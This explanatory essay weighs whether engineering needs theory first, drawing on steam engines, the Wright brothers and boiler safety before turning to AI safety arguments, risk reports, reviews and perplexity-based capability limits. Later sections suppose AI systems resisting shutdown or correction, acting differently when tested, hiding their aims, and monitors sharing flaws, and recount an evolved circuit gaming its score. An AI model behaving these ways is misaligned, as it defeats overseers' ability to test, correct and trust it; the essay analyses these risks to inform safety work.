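### The steam engine

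LeCun's best example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water from mines by 1712, and a version of it was in use throughout the mining regions of south-west England by the late 1700s, according to the University of Houston. Carnot did not publish his theory of heat engines until 1824, and physicists settled the laws of thermodynamics around 1850.

Newcomen's engine depended on an older discovery, that the atmosphere has weight. Steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the air outside pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Otto von Guericke had demonstrated the force of the atmosphere on a piston in the 1650s, and Denis Papin had moved a small piston by condensing steam in 1690. Newcomen was an ironmonger, and nobody knows how much of this work he had heard about.

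Thermodynamics came after the steam engine, but it was still useful to engine builders. Carnot's result, in its later form, is that no engine can turn more than a fraction 1 − *C*/*H* of its heat into work, where *H* and *C* are the temperatures at which it takes in and gives off heat, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 degrees above absolute zero) and a condenser at 30 °C (303), the limit is 19%. With steam at 200 °C, it is 36%. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel set out to build an engine that followed Carnot's ideal cycle, found that he could not, and changed the design by experiment until it ran.

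### The Wright brothers

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began designing gliders in 1899, they could already calculate a wing's lift. NASA gives the equation they used:

*L* = *k* × *V*² × *A* × *c*

*L* is the lift in pounds, *V* is the speed of the air in miles per hour, and *A* is the wing's area in square feet. The pressure coefficient, *k*, is the force on one square foot of flat plate facing a wind of one mile per hour. The lift coefficient, *c*, is the wing's lift as a fraction of the force on a flat plate of the same area. It depends on the wing's shape and angle.

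The Wrights took *c* from a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pilot. For *k* they used 0.005, as Lilienthal had. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, others had derived this figure from John Smeaton's 1759 paper on windmills and watermills. Published values of *k* ranged from 0.0027 to 0.005.

The Wright brothers designed their 1901 glider to lift 250 pounds, including a pilot, in a 15-mile-per-hour wind. Its wings had an area of 308 square feet. Since 0.005 × 15² × 308 is about 347 pounds, they must have assumed a lift coefficient, *c*, of about 0.72. In the air, the glider produced only a third of the predicted lift, according to NASA's *1901 bicycle tests*.

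That autumn the brothers tested Lilienthal's table by mounting a bicycle wheel horizontally on the front of a bicycle and riding it. They attached a curved surface and a flat plate to the wheel so that the wind would push them in opposite directions. Wilbur Wright (1901), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, told Chanute, an engineer who advised them, that the two should have balanced with the curved surface at 5 degrees, but it took 18. While looking for other errors, he found that measurements by Samuel Langley, the US Weather Bureau and the English meteorologist W. H. Dines all put the air pressure coefficient, *k*, at about two-thirds of the accepted value. He saw no good reason to use a value above 0.0033, which is close to the modern value of 0.00326.

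| 1901 glider in a wind of 15 miles per hour | Lift |
|---|---|
| Predicted with *k* = 0.005 | 250 pounds |
| Predicted with *k* = 0.0033 | 165 pounds |
| Produced, at a third of the first prediction | about 83 pounds |

The new coefficient therefore explains only about half of the shortfall. Wilbur told Chanute he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was also badly wrong. But the brothers then built a wind tunnel, with balances made from hacksaw blades and bits of wire, and *Kitty Hawk in a Box* reports that by mid-December they had found the table largely correct. It was correct for Lilienthal's wings, which had a different outline from theirs.

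The balance compared a model wing's lift directly with the force on a flat plate in the same wind. That ratio is *c*, so the brothers could measure it without knowing *k*. They tested nearly fifty shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in 2.5-degree steps. They measured more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45, which seemed so odd that they doubted the result. If it was true, a weather vane with two plates set 80 degrees apart should not stay pointed straight into the wind, because any small turn would increase the pressure on the plate pushing it further round. They built one, and it swung to one side as predicted.

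The Wrights used their own tables to design the 1902 glider, which made nearly a thousand flights, and then the powered machine of 1903. They had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but after a century of use the engineers had only rules of thumb. The brothers were not in a position to run a long series of trials, so they argued for months until they understood how a propeller works, treating it as a wing that travels in a spiral. In their 1908 account in The Century, they wrote that they built their first propellers "entirely from calculation". These propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had managed.

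People who favour building first can point out that nobody had a satisfactory theory of why a wing lifts when the Wright brothers flew in 1903. Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed the mathematics of lift between 1902 and 1906, and Ludwig Prandtl's theory of real wings followed during the First World War. The brothers also wrote that they started with "absolute faith in the existing scientific data" and eventually discarded it all. Advocates of theory can reply that the Wrights succeeded where others had failed because they had an equation and calculated with it. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a person who only knows that birds fly will struggle to build a flying machine, and needs a concept of lift.

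The Wrights fit the third view best. Their equation was a predictive science in the sense used for scaling laws, with a known form and constants that had to be measured. The constants they used at first were misleading, as the first scaling laws were for the builders of language models. But because they had an equation, they could ask which number in it was wrong. Simon and colleagues describe the aeroplane as the product of trial and error and inspiration from nature, which leaves out most of what the brothers did in the autumn of 1901.

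The Wright brothers still had no theory of the whole machine. In 1904 and 1905, their airplane sometimes rolled over in a turn despite anything the pilot could do, and once it hit a thorn tree. They did not fully fix the problem until the end of September 1905, nearly two years after their first powered flight.

### Radio, computers and the chain reaction

LeCun paired radio and data communication with information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948, a century after the telegraph and half a century after radio. The theory sets a limit on how fast anyone can send messages reliably through a noisy channel. For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the limit is about 30,000 bits per second. Shannon proved that codes could come arbitrarily close to the limit, and engineers spent decades looking for practical ones.

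Radio itself came from a different theory. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell combined the laws of electricity and magnetism into equations whose solutions included waves. From laboratory measurements of electric charge he calculated that the waves would travel at about 311,000 kilometres per second, close to the 315,000 that Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. Heinrich Hertz looked for Maxwell's waves in the late 1880s, made them with sparks and detected them across a room. Guglielmo Marconi adapted similar equipment to send messages in the 1890s.

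In radio, experiment sometimes came before theory. In 1879 David Hughes noticed that a spark could produce a click in a receiver far down the street. Members of the Royal Society told him that this was ordinary magnetic induction, and he did not publish. In 1901 Marconi reported a signal from across the Atlantic, although radio waves should not have followed the curve of the Earth that far. Physicists then proposed that a layer high in the atmosphere reflects the waves.

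Whether theory came before the computer also depends on which theory you count. Universities set up computer science departments in the 1960s, and the theory of which problems are hard for computers dates from about the same time. But Alan Turing described his universal machine in 1936, twelve years before the first stored-program computer ran in Manchester. The universal machine reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it, so a single device can do any computation with the right instructions. A stored-program computer likewise keeps its instructions in the same memory as its data.

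Historians disagree about how much the engineers took from Turing's paper. John von Neumann knew the paper, and his 1945 report set out the design most of the engineers followed. Turing also designed a computer that year. However, several people had already built automatic calculating machines, and the builders' most pressing problem was making a large, fast memory. Theory had a clearer influence on the circuits. In 1937 Shannon showed that engineers could design switching circuits with an algebra of true and false that George Boole had published in the 1850s.

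The nuclear chain reaction is the best case for theory. Leo Szilard thought of it in 1933, more than five years before anyone knew that uranium atoms could split. If each splitting atom causes *k* others to split on average, a hundred generations multiply the activity by *k*¹⁰⁰. When *k* is 0.99, the activity falls to about 37% of its starting level, and when *k* is 1.01, it grows 2.7 times. A builder who piled up uranium and graphite without this idea would have seen little of interest until *k* passed 1, and then might have been in serious danger. Enrico Fermi's team measured smaller piles first, predicted how many layers they would need, and started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

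Even in nuclear weapons design, a calculation could go badly wrong. In 1954 American designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because one form of lithium in the bomb added to the explosion when they had assumed it would hardly react. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

### Why boilers stopped exploding

Steam engines were in use long before people could keep their boilers from bursting. The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat was in 1816, and one historian estimates that such explosions had killed about 3,270 people by 1848. In April 1838, the *Moselle* blew up near Cincinnati, killing well over a hundred people.

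Engineers had several theories about why boilers exploded. Some thought that water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen inside the boiler and the hydrogen exploded. Others thought that water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam and burst it, or that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested these theories in the 1830s, with the first money the US government ever gave to private research. The investigators watched water boil in a glass cylinder and blew up boilers in a quarry. They showed that water does not break down in this way, that adding water to a hot boiler lowers the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure can be just as deadly as a sudden one.

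Congress passed a weak steamboat inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. The second law required inspectors to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails this test cracks or leaks instead of exploding. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, estimated yearly explosion rates for steamboats on the western rivers. Their estimates average as follows.

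| Years | Explosions per 100 million person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 4.4 |
| 1847–51 | 0.9 |
| 1853–60 | 0.2 |

They found that the 1838 law had no measurable effect and that the 1852 law had a large one. They also found that travel had been getting safer for decades before that. Much of the early improvement came from small changes made by mechanics. For example, the pumps that fed the boilers originally ran off the main shaft, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. The water level fell and the exposed metal overheated. By the early 1850s many boats had a separate pump that could run at the dock. People knew that low water was linked to explosions long before they understood why.

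Leveson's *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* gives a gloomier account. It says that safety devices failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and that accident rates dropped only after they did, well after the middle of the nineteenth century. Figures from Langlois and colleagues count against this for steamboats. Between 1825 and 1851, explosions rose from four to ten a year, which made it seem at the time that safety was not improving, but traffic grew about 36-fold, so the risk to each traveller fell.

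Thermodynamics had little to do with the improvement. A typical western boiler was a cylinder 42 inches across, made of quarter-inch iron. The stress in its wall is the pressure times the radius divided by the thickness, or 9,240 pounds per square inch at a steam pressure of 110. Good wrought iron broke at around 50,000, so a sound boiler had a wide margin, even with weaker riveted seams. Explosions happened when overheating, corrosion, poor iron or a reckless engineer used up that margin. Thermodynamics explains why the explosions were so violent, but an engineer could not use it to predict which boiler would burst. At 110 pounds per square inch the water is at about 173 °C, and if the boiler bursts, about a seventh of the water turns to steam at once and fills over 200 times the space that all the water had taken up.

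Science did not always produce good safety devices either. After the 1852 law, the Treasury introduced a patented safety guard that failed, and working engineers rebelled against it (Bernhardt 2008, *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion*). Safety in Engineering's *Learning from ignorance* (2022) describes progress over many decades as largely empirical, with designers and operators learning from accidents. They were still learning in 1905, when a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state rules that followed limited cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, according to *The True Harnessing of Steam*, published by ASME, a society of mechanical engineers. ASME published its first boiler code in 1914, two centuries after Newcomen's engine and ninety years after Carnot's theory.

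### Arguing from examples

Each of these technologies drew on several theories, some older than the machine and some younger. Radio can therefore be cited as evidence for either order, because Maxwell's theory came before it and Shannon's came after. LeCun explains theory's late arrival by saying that theorists ignore complicated things until they matter in practice. This fits Carnot well and Kepler fairly well, but it does not fit Turing, who was working on a question about the foundations of mathematics.

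Lists of inventions also leave out failures. Inventors were trying to build perpetual motion machines before thermodynamics explained why none would ever run, and some kept trying afterward. Maxim spent $100,000 on a flying machine and gave up. LeCun listed only successes, so his list doesn't show how often people succeed when they build without a theory.

The examples do refute the claim that people can't build a complicated machine until someone has explained how it works. People can even build one while believing the wrong explanation. The Montgolfier brothers flew the first hot-air balloons in 1783 thinking that smoke provided the lift.

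Builders seem to manage best without a theory when even a poor version of the machine does something useful, because they can then tell whether each change helps. Newcomen's engine wasted most of its coal but still pumped water, and a bad glider still glides a little. But a uranium pile just below the threshold for a chain reaction produces almost no power, and its builders needed a theory to know that they were close. Training a neural network is more like building a glider, since engineers can measure a small improvement in the loss and keep whatever caused it. Deutsch could answer that the ability to create explanations is more like the chain reaction, and that nothing engineers now measure shows how near they are to it. The history of steam engines and aeroplanes cannot settle that question, and the performance of AI systems on problems that need new explanations is much better evidence.

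## Whether a system can be relied on without a theory of it

An engineer who trains a network can watch its loss fall, but cannot similarly measure the chance that it will do something disastrous in a situation nobody has tried. In his 2015 essay for MIRI, Soares gave this as his main reason for wanting a theory. He argued that researchers would want to be unusually confident in a machine smarter than people before they ran it in the real world, and that extensive testing would be "essential, but not sufficient". They would also have to understand how the machine searches for solutions, and why they should expect it to find only acceptable ones.

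### The circuit that became a radio

Soares's example was a circuit that Bird and Layzell described in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* in 2002. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, in this case 25,000 times a second. He wanted it to work without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the timing. He put ten transistors on a board with switches that could connect them in any combination. A computer tried many wirings on the real board, scored each one, and combined the better ones to make the next generation.

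Ten transistors rarely start to oscillate by chance, so to get the process going Layzell also rewarded strong output, even if it was only noise. Ten of his twenty runs produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits also scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that they were not oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers, with the printed tracks on the board serving as an aerial and the transistors amplifying signals from nearby computers. The scoring program measured the output for only two thousandths of a second, or fifty cycles of a true oscillator, and the radio signals stayed steady for that long.

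In retelling this, Soares wrote that the circuit had avoided the board's built-in capacitors, but Layzell had left capacitors out on purpose. This small mistake does not affect the argument. A circuit that depends on a nearby computer is useless as a general-purpose oscillator, and nobody would have found the problem on a simulated board, because a simulated track picks up radio only if someone programs it to. When the experimenters simulated their successful oscillators with all the stray capacitance they expected, the simulated versions did not oscillate. Some of the real ones stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

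An automatic search can find a design that scores well for reasons its makers never considered, and the design may depend on conditions that nobody wrote down. This is a real danger with trained systems too, because their makers also search for whatever scores well. But another test, with the oscilloscope, exposed the radio. The experimenters already had the relevant theory, since physicists had understood aerials for a century, but nobody had thought to apply it to the tracks on a circuit board. A general mathematics of search would not have given them reason to worry about the computer across the room either. The example is good evidence that passing one test is not enough, but much weaker evidence that the remedy is a theory of the kind Soares wanted.

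### Trust without explanation

People rely on many things they cannot explain. Psychiatrists have treated bipolar disorder with lithium since about 1949 and still do not agree on how it works. They trust it because of trials and long experience. Perhaps people can come to trust AI the same way, through testing, gradual introduction and close monitoring.

We can calculate how strong this kind of evidence is. If a drug harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *np* is 3. After 3,000 patients have taken the drug without harm, doctors can be 95% confident that it harms fewer than one in a thousand. If a million people then take it, it could still harm almost a thousand of them, so doctors and companies keep watching for harm after the drug goes on sale. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999 and withdrew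 it in 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it and a long trial had found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

Aviation depends on testing less than it seems to. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would, by the same calculation, take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one aircraft. Engineers rely instead on the physics of the parts, the record of past accidents, and backups. If three computers each have a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given hour, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in that hour is one in a billion.

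Independent failures are hard to get in software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. They ran each on a million test cases, and the programs failed on the same cases far more often than expected by chance. The problem is worse for a thousand copies of one AI model, which share every flaw because their weights are identical. A second model that monitors the first may share many of its flaws if the two had similar training.

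Soares and Yudkowsky would add that medicine and aviation learn from failures that society survives, even when patients or passengers die, and from tests that resemble ordinary use. Society survived the failures of the de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, but the company's tests had not resembled ordinary use closely enough. The company had pressurised a test cabin more than 16,000 times before the metal gave way, yet in 1954 two Comets broke up in the air after 1,290 and 900 pressurised flights. Investigators concluded that an earlier test of the same cabin at much higher pressure had slightly stretched the metal at the corners of the windows, making it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the aircraft in service. Airlines stopped flying the Comet, and later designers used what the investigators had learned.

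If an AI system could stop people from switching it off or correcting it, they might not get to build a second version. It might also behave differently in tests, because a language model, unlike a drug in a trial, can pick up signs that someone is evaluating it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argues that its models pose little danger, lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. It also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make tests on smaller models a poor guide to larger ones.

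This rejoinder applies only to failures that people cannot undo. A model that miscalculates refunds is like the painkillers, in that its users can find the problem and fix it. Most uses of AI are like that, so ordinary testing and monitoring may be enough. But someone has to decide beforehand which failures people will be able to undo, and experience with recoverable failures does little to help them decide.

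### What MIRI's mathematics produced

MIRI chose its research problems by asking what people would still be unable to solve if the task were far simpler. Soares hoped the answers would help designers whatever kind of machine they built, and he took probability theory as his model. Mathematicians ran into paradoxes about chance for hundreds of years before Andrey Kolmogorov gave the subject firm foundations. Engineers can now use it to find certain faults before running a system. For example, a system that learns by multiplying its current probabilities by the weight of new evidence can never come to believe anything it initially gave a probability of zero, so an engineer can check for those zeros in advance.

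The agenda covered how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, how it should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could justifiably trust a more powerful successor. MIRI's best-known result came from another topic on the agenda, uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so anyone who knows what π is should be certain of its 10¹⁰⁰th digit, which nobody can calculate. A sensible person would give each possible digit a probability of 10%.

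In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that arrives at such answers. It works like a market in mathematical statements. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true, so the share's price serves as a probability. The one condition on the prices is that no trader who chooses trades by a reasonably fast computation can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

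Suppose the market charges 20 cents a share for claims that various distant digits of π are 7, although only about one in ten is true. A trader who sells these shares collects 20 cents on each and pays out 10 cents on average. By keeping the bets small compared with the money in hand, the trader could grow rich without limit. The condition rules this out, so the prices must eventually approach 10 cents. The same reasoning applies to any pattern that a trader could spot quickly enough. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that their algorithm meets the condition and that, as a result, its prices settle down and become free of contradictions in the long run.

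Unlike AIXI, the algorithm could run on a computer, but far too slowly to be useful. Its guarantees concern the long run, with no practical limit on how long that is, so the prices on any particular day could be absurd. It is an elegant solution in principle to one part of the problem, but an engineer cannot use it to determine whether a language model's next answer will be safe.

The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that had given MIRI money, was doubtful about the whole agenda. In 2017 the head of its work on technical AI safety agreed that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about advanced AI unless they had some account of what it was doing. But he gave MIRI's programme only a 20% chance of significantly helping to build safe AI, even if the programme matured and little other safety research took place, and 10% after allowing for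 other research. He had found no case of anyone using a complete set of axioms to predict or fix a problem in an actual AI system. He preferred to train machines to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. Later that year the foundation nevertheless gave MIRI a larger grant, partly because an outside expert had been very impressed by logical induction.

He was right about which approach developers would use. They train language models on human text and then on human judgements of the models' answers, with no visible use of MIRI's theories. Whether this training makes the models safe is a separate question, and his hopes depended on people becoming confident about what a machine had learned.

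In 2018 MIRI itself put more effort into newer research that it mostly kept private, and by the end of 2020 it said that this work had largely failed. Since 2024 it has put policy and public communication ahead of research, and the group working on its original agenda left that year. MIRI's leaders had come to doubt that anyone would finish the theory before dangerous machines arrived, though they had not decided that it was unnecessary. They now want governments to stop the race to build such machines. People who still think a theory of this kind is essential to safety therefore have to explain how anyone would get the time to develop it.

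### Guarantees about outcomes

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed "guaranteed safe AI", a way to get guarantees about an AI system without a theory of the system itself. It needs a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, a precise statement of which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier to check a proof that the system's actions will avoid those outcomes or keep their probability below a stated limit.

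For example, a network might choose doses for an insulin pump. The model might be that each unit of insulin lowers a patient's blood sugar by between 1 and 3 millimoles per litre, and that the sensor is wrong by at most 1. The safety requirement is that blood sugar never falls below 4. If the sensor reads 12, the true level is at least 11. Two units could lower it to 5 at worst, so the verifier allows that dose, but three could lower it to 2, so the verifier blocks them. This check works however the network chose the dose, and whether or not anyone understands the network.

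This requires a theory of the world rather than of the machine. If the patient goes for a run, each unit of insulin may lower blood sugar by more than 3, and the guarantee no longer applies. Shakey's proofs depended on their axioms in the same way. A model of blood sugar can be cautious enough to cover exercise, but it would then block some useful doses. It would be much harder to write down how an agent's emails, purchases and code affect a whole society, or which of the results count as harm. Supporters hope to begin with confined uses and to have AI systems help write the models.

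The record of verified software suggests what such proofs can do and how they fail. In 2009 a team in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core of about 9,000 lines of code, does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took around twenty person-years. In 2018 researchers revealed that programs on ordinary processors could steal secrets by timing certain operations. The proof was still correct, but it did not cover timing. Like the radio signals in Layzell's laboratory, timing was a physical effect that the people involved had left out of their description.

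By 2026 the proofs have become much less of an obstacle, because AI systems can now write long ones that a computer checks. Someone must still decide what the model of the world should contain. Anthropic's case for its most advanced models is a chain of judgements about likelihood rather than a proof of this kind. One of those judgements is that the company's experience with earlier models makes hidden dangers in the new ones "unlikely".

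### Safe because limited

That report addresses the risk of misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Anthropic argues that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Each of its four supporting claims is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims draw on earlier models, experiments with deliberately adverse training, the way the company trained these particular models, and tests of the models themselves.

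Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case, but only if they could fail separately. If each of the four pieces of evidence independently halved the odds of misalignment, they would cut the odds to a sixteenth. But if a model that hid its aims well would have produced all four anyway, they would hardly change the odds. This is the same difficulty as with the backup computers on an aircraft, except that nobody has a good way to measure how closely the four are connected.

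METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's arguments more than once. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk of sabotage by two earlier models was low, partly because their abilities were limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 2026 was also low, mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They thought the report fell well short of ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk.

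The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed it, although Jurkovic and colleagues write that the company removed nothing and that their conclusions did not change. Even so, it is the best outside judgement on this point, and it gives little support to the view that testing and repair will be enough. A model that cannot cause a catastrophe is safe whatever its aims, so its good record is little evidence about those aims. The reassurance also weakens as models become more capable.

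If a system is safe mainly because its capabilities are limited, someone has to be able to tell when it is nearing the limit. Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive unpublished data, agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

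### Perplexity as a speed limit

Companies began to discuss limits on capability itself in November 2026. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards ready before each increase in capability. This requires a way to measure how capable a model is.

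A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next. The product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that scaling laws forecast, so Pachocki had picked the quantity that researchers understand best.

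Pachocki also published figures for OpenAI's own models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses the results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen about seven times as fast since then.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and nearly all the improvement came from later stages of training. A limit set at GPT-4's perplexity would have slowed progress very little in those years.

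Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. He fitted a line to 19 downloadable reasoning models, predicting each one's score on a general capability index from its perplexity and release date. With perplexity held constant, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best such models. On these figures, a cap would at most halve the pace, but the effect could be quite different for the leading companies' models, especially if a cap pushed those companies to put more effort into improving them in other ways.

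Companies could also comply in name only. Ivanov mentions a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity on such text is infinite, but it could be excellent in every other way. Even honest comparisons between companies need care, because models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each needing 200 bits to encode it. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is 4, and if the other splits it into 80, its perplexity is 5.7. Researchers can correct for this, as Ivanov did, if everyone uses the same text and the same correction.

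Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who had worked on OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. He published Anthropic's own curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure.

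The two companies agree that they should be able to slow down, but disagree about what to measure. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a rule that needs no measure of capability. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Compliance with this rule is easy to check, but the wait is the same length whether the new model is slightly or vastly better than the last one.

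Steamboat inspectors in 1852 could set a pressure limit without thermodynamics because pressure strained the boiler, and any good gauge gave the same reading. Perplexity has no such known connection with danger. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values on OpenAI's chart. The learning mechanics that Simon and colleagues hope for might explain the curve's shape, but a regulator would also need to know what a model can do at each point on it.
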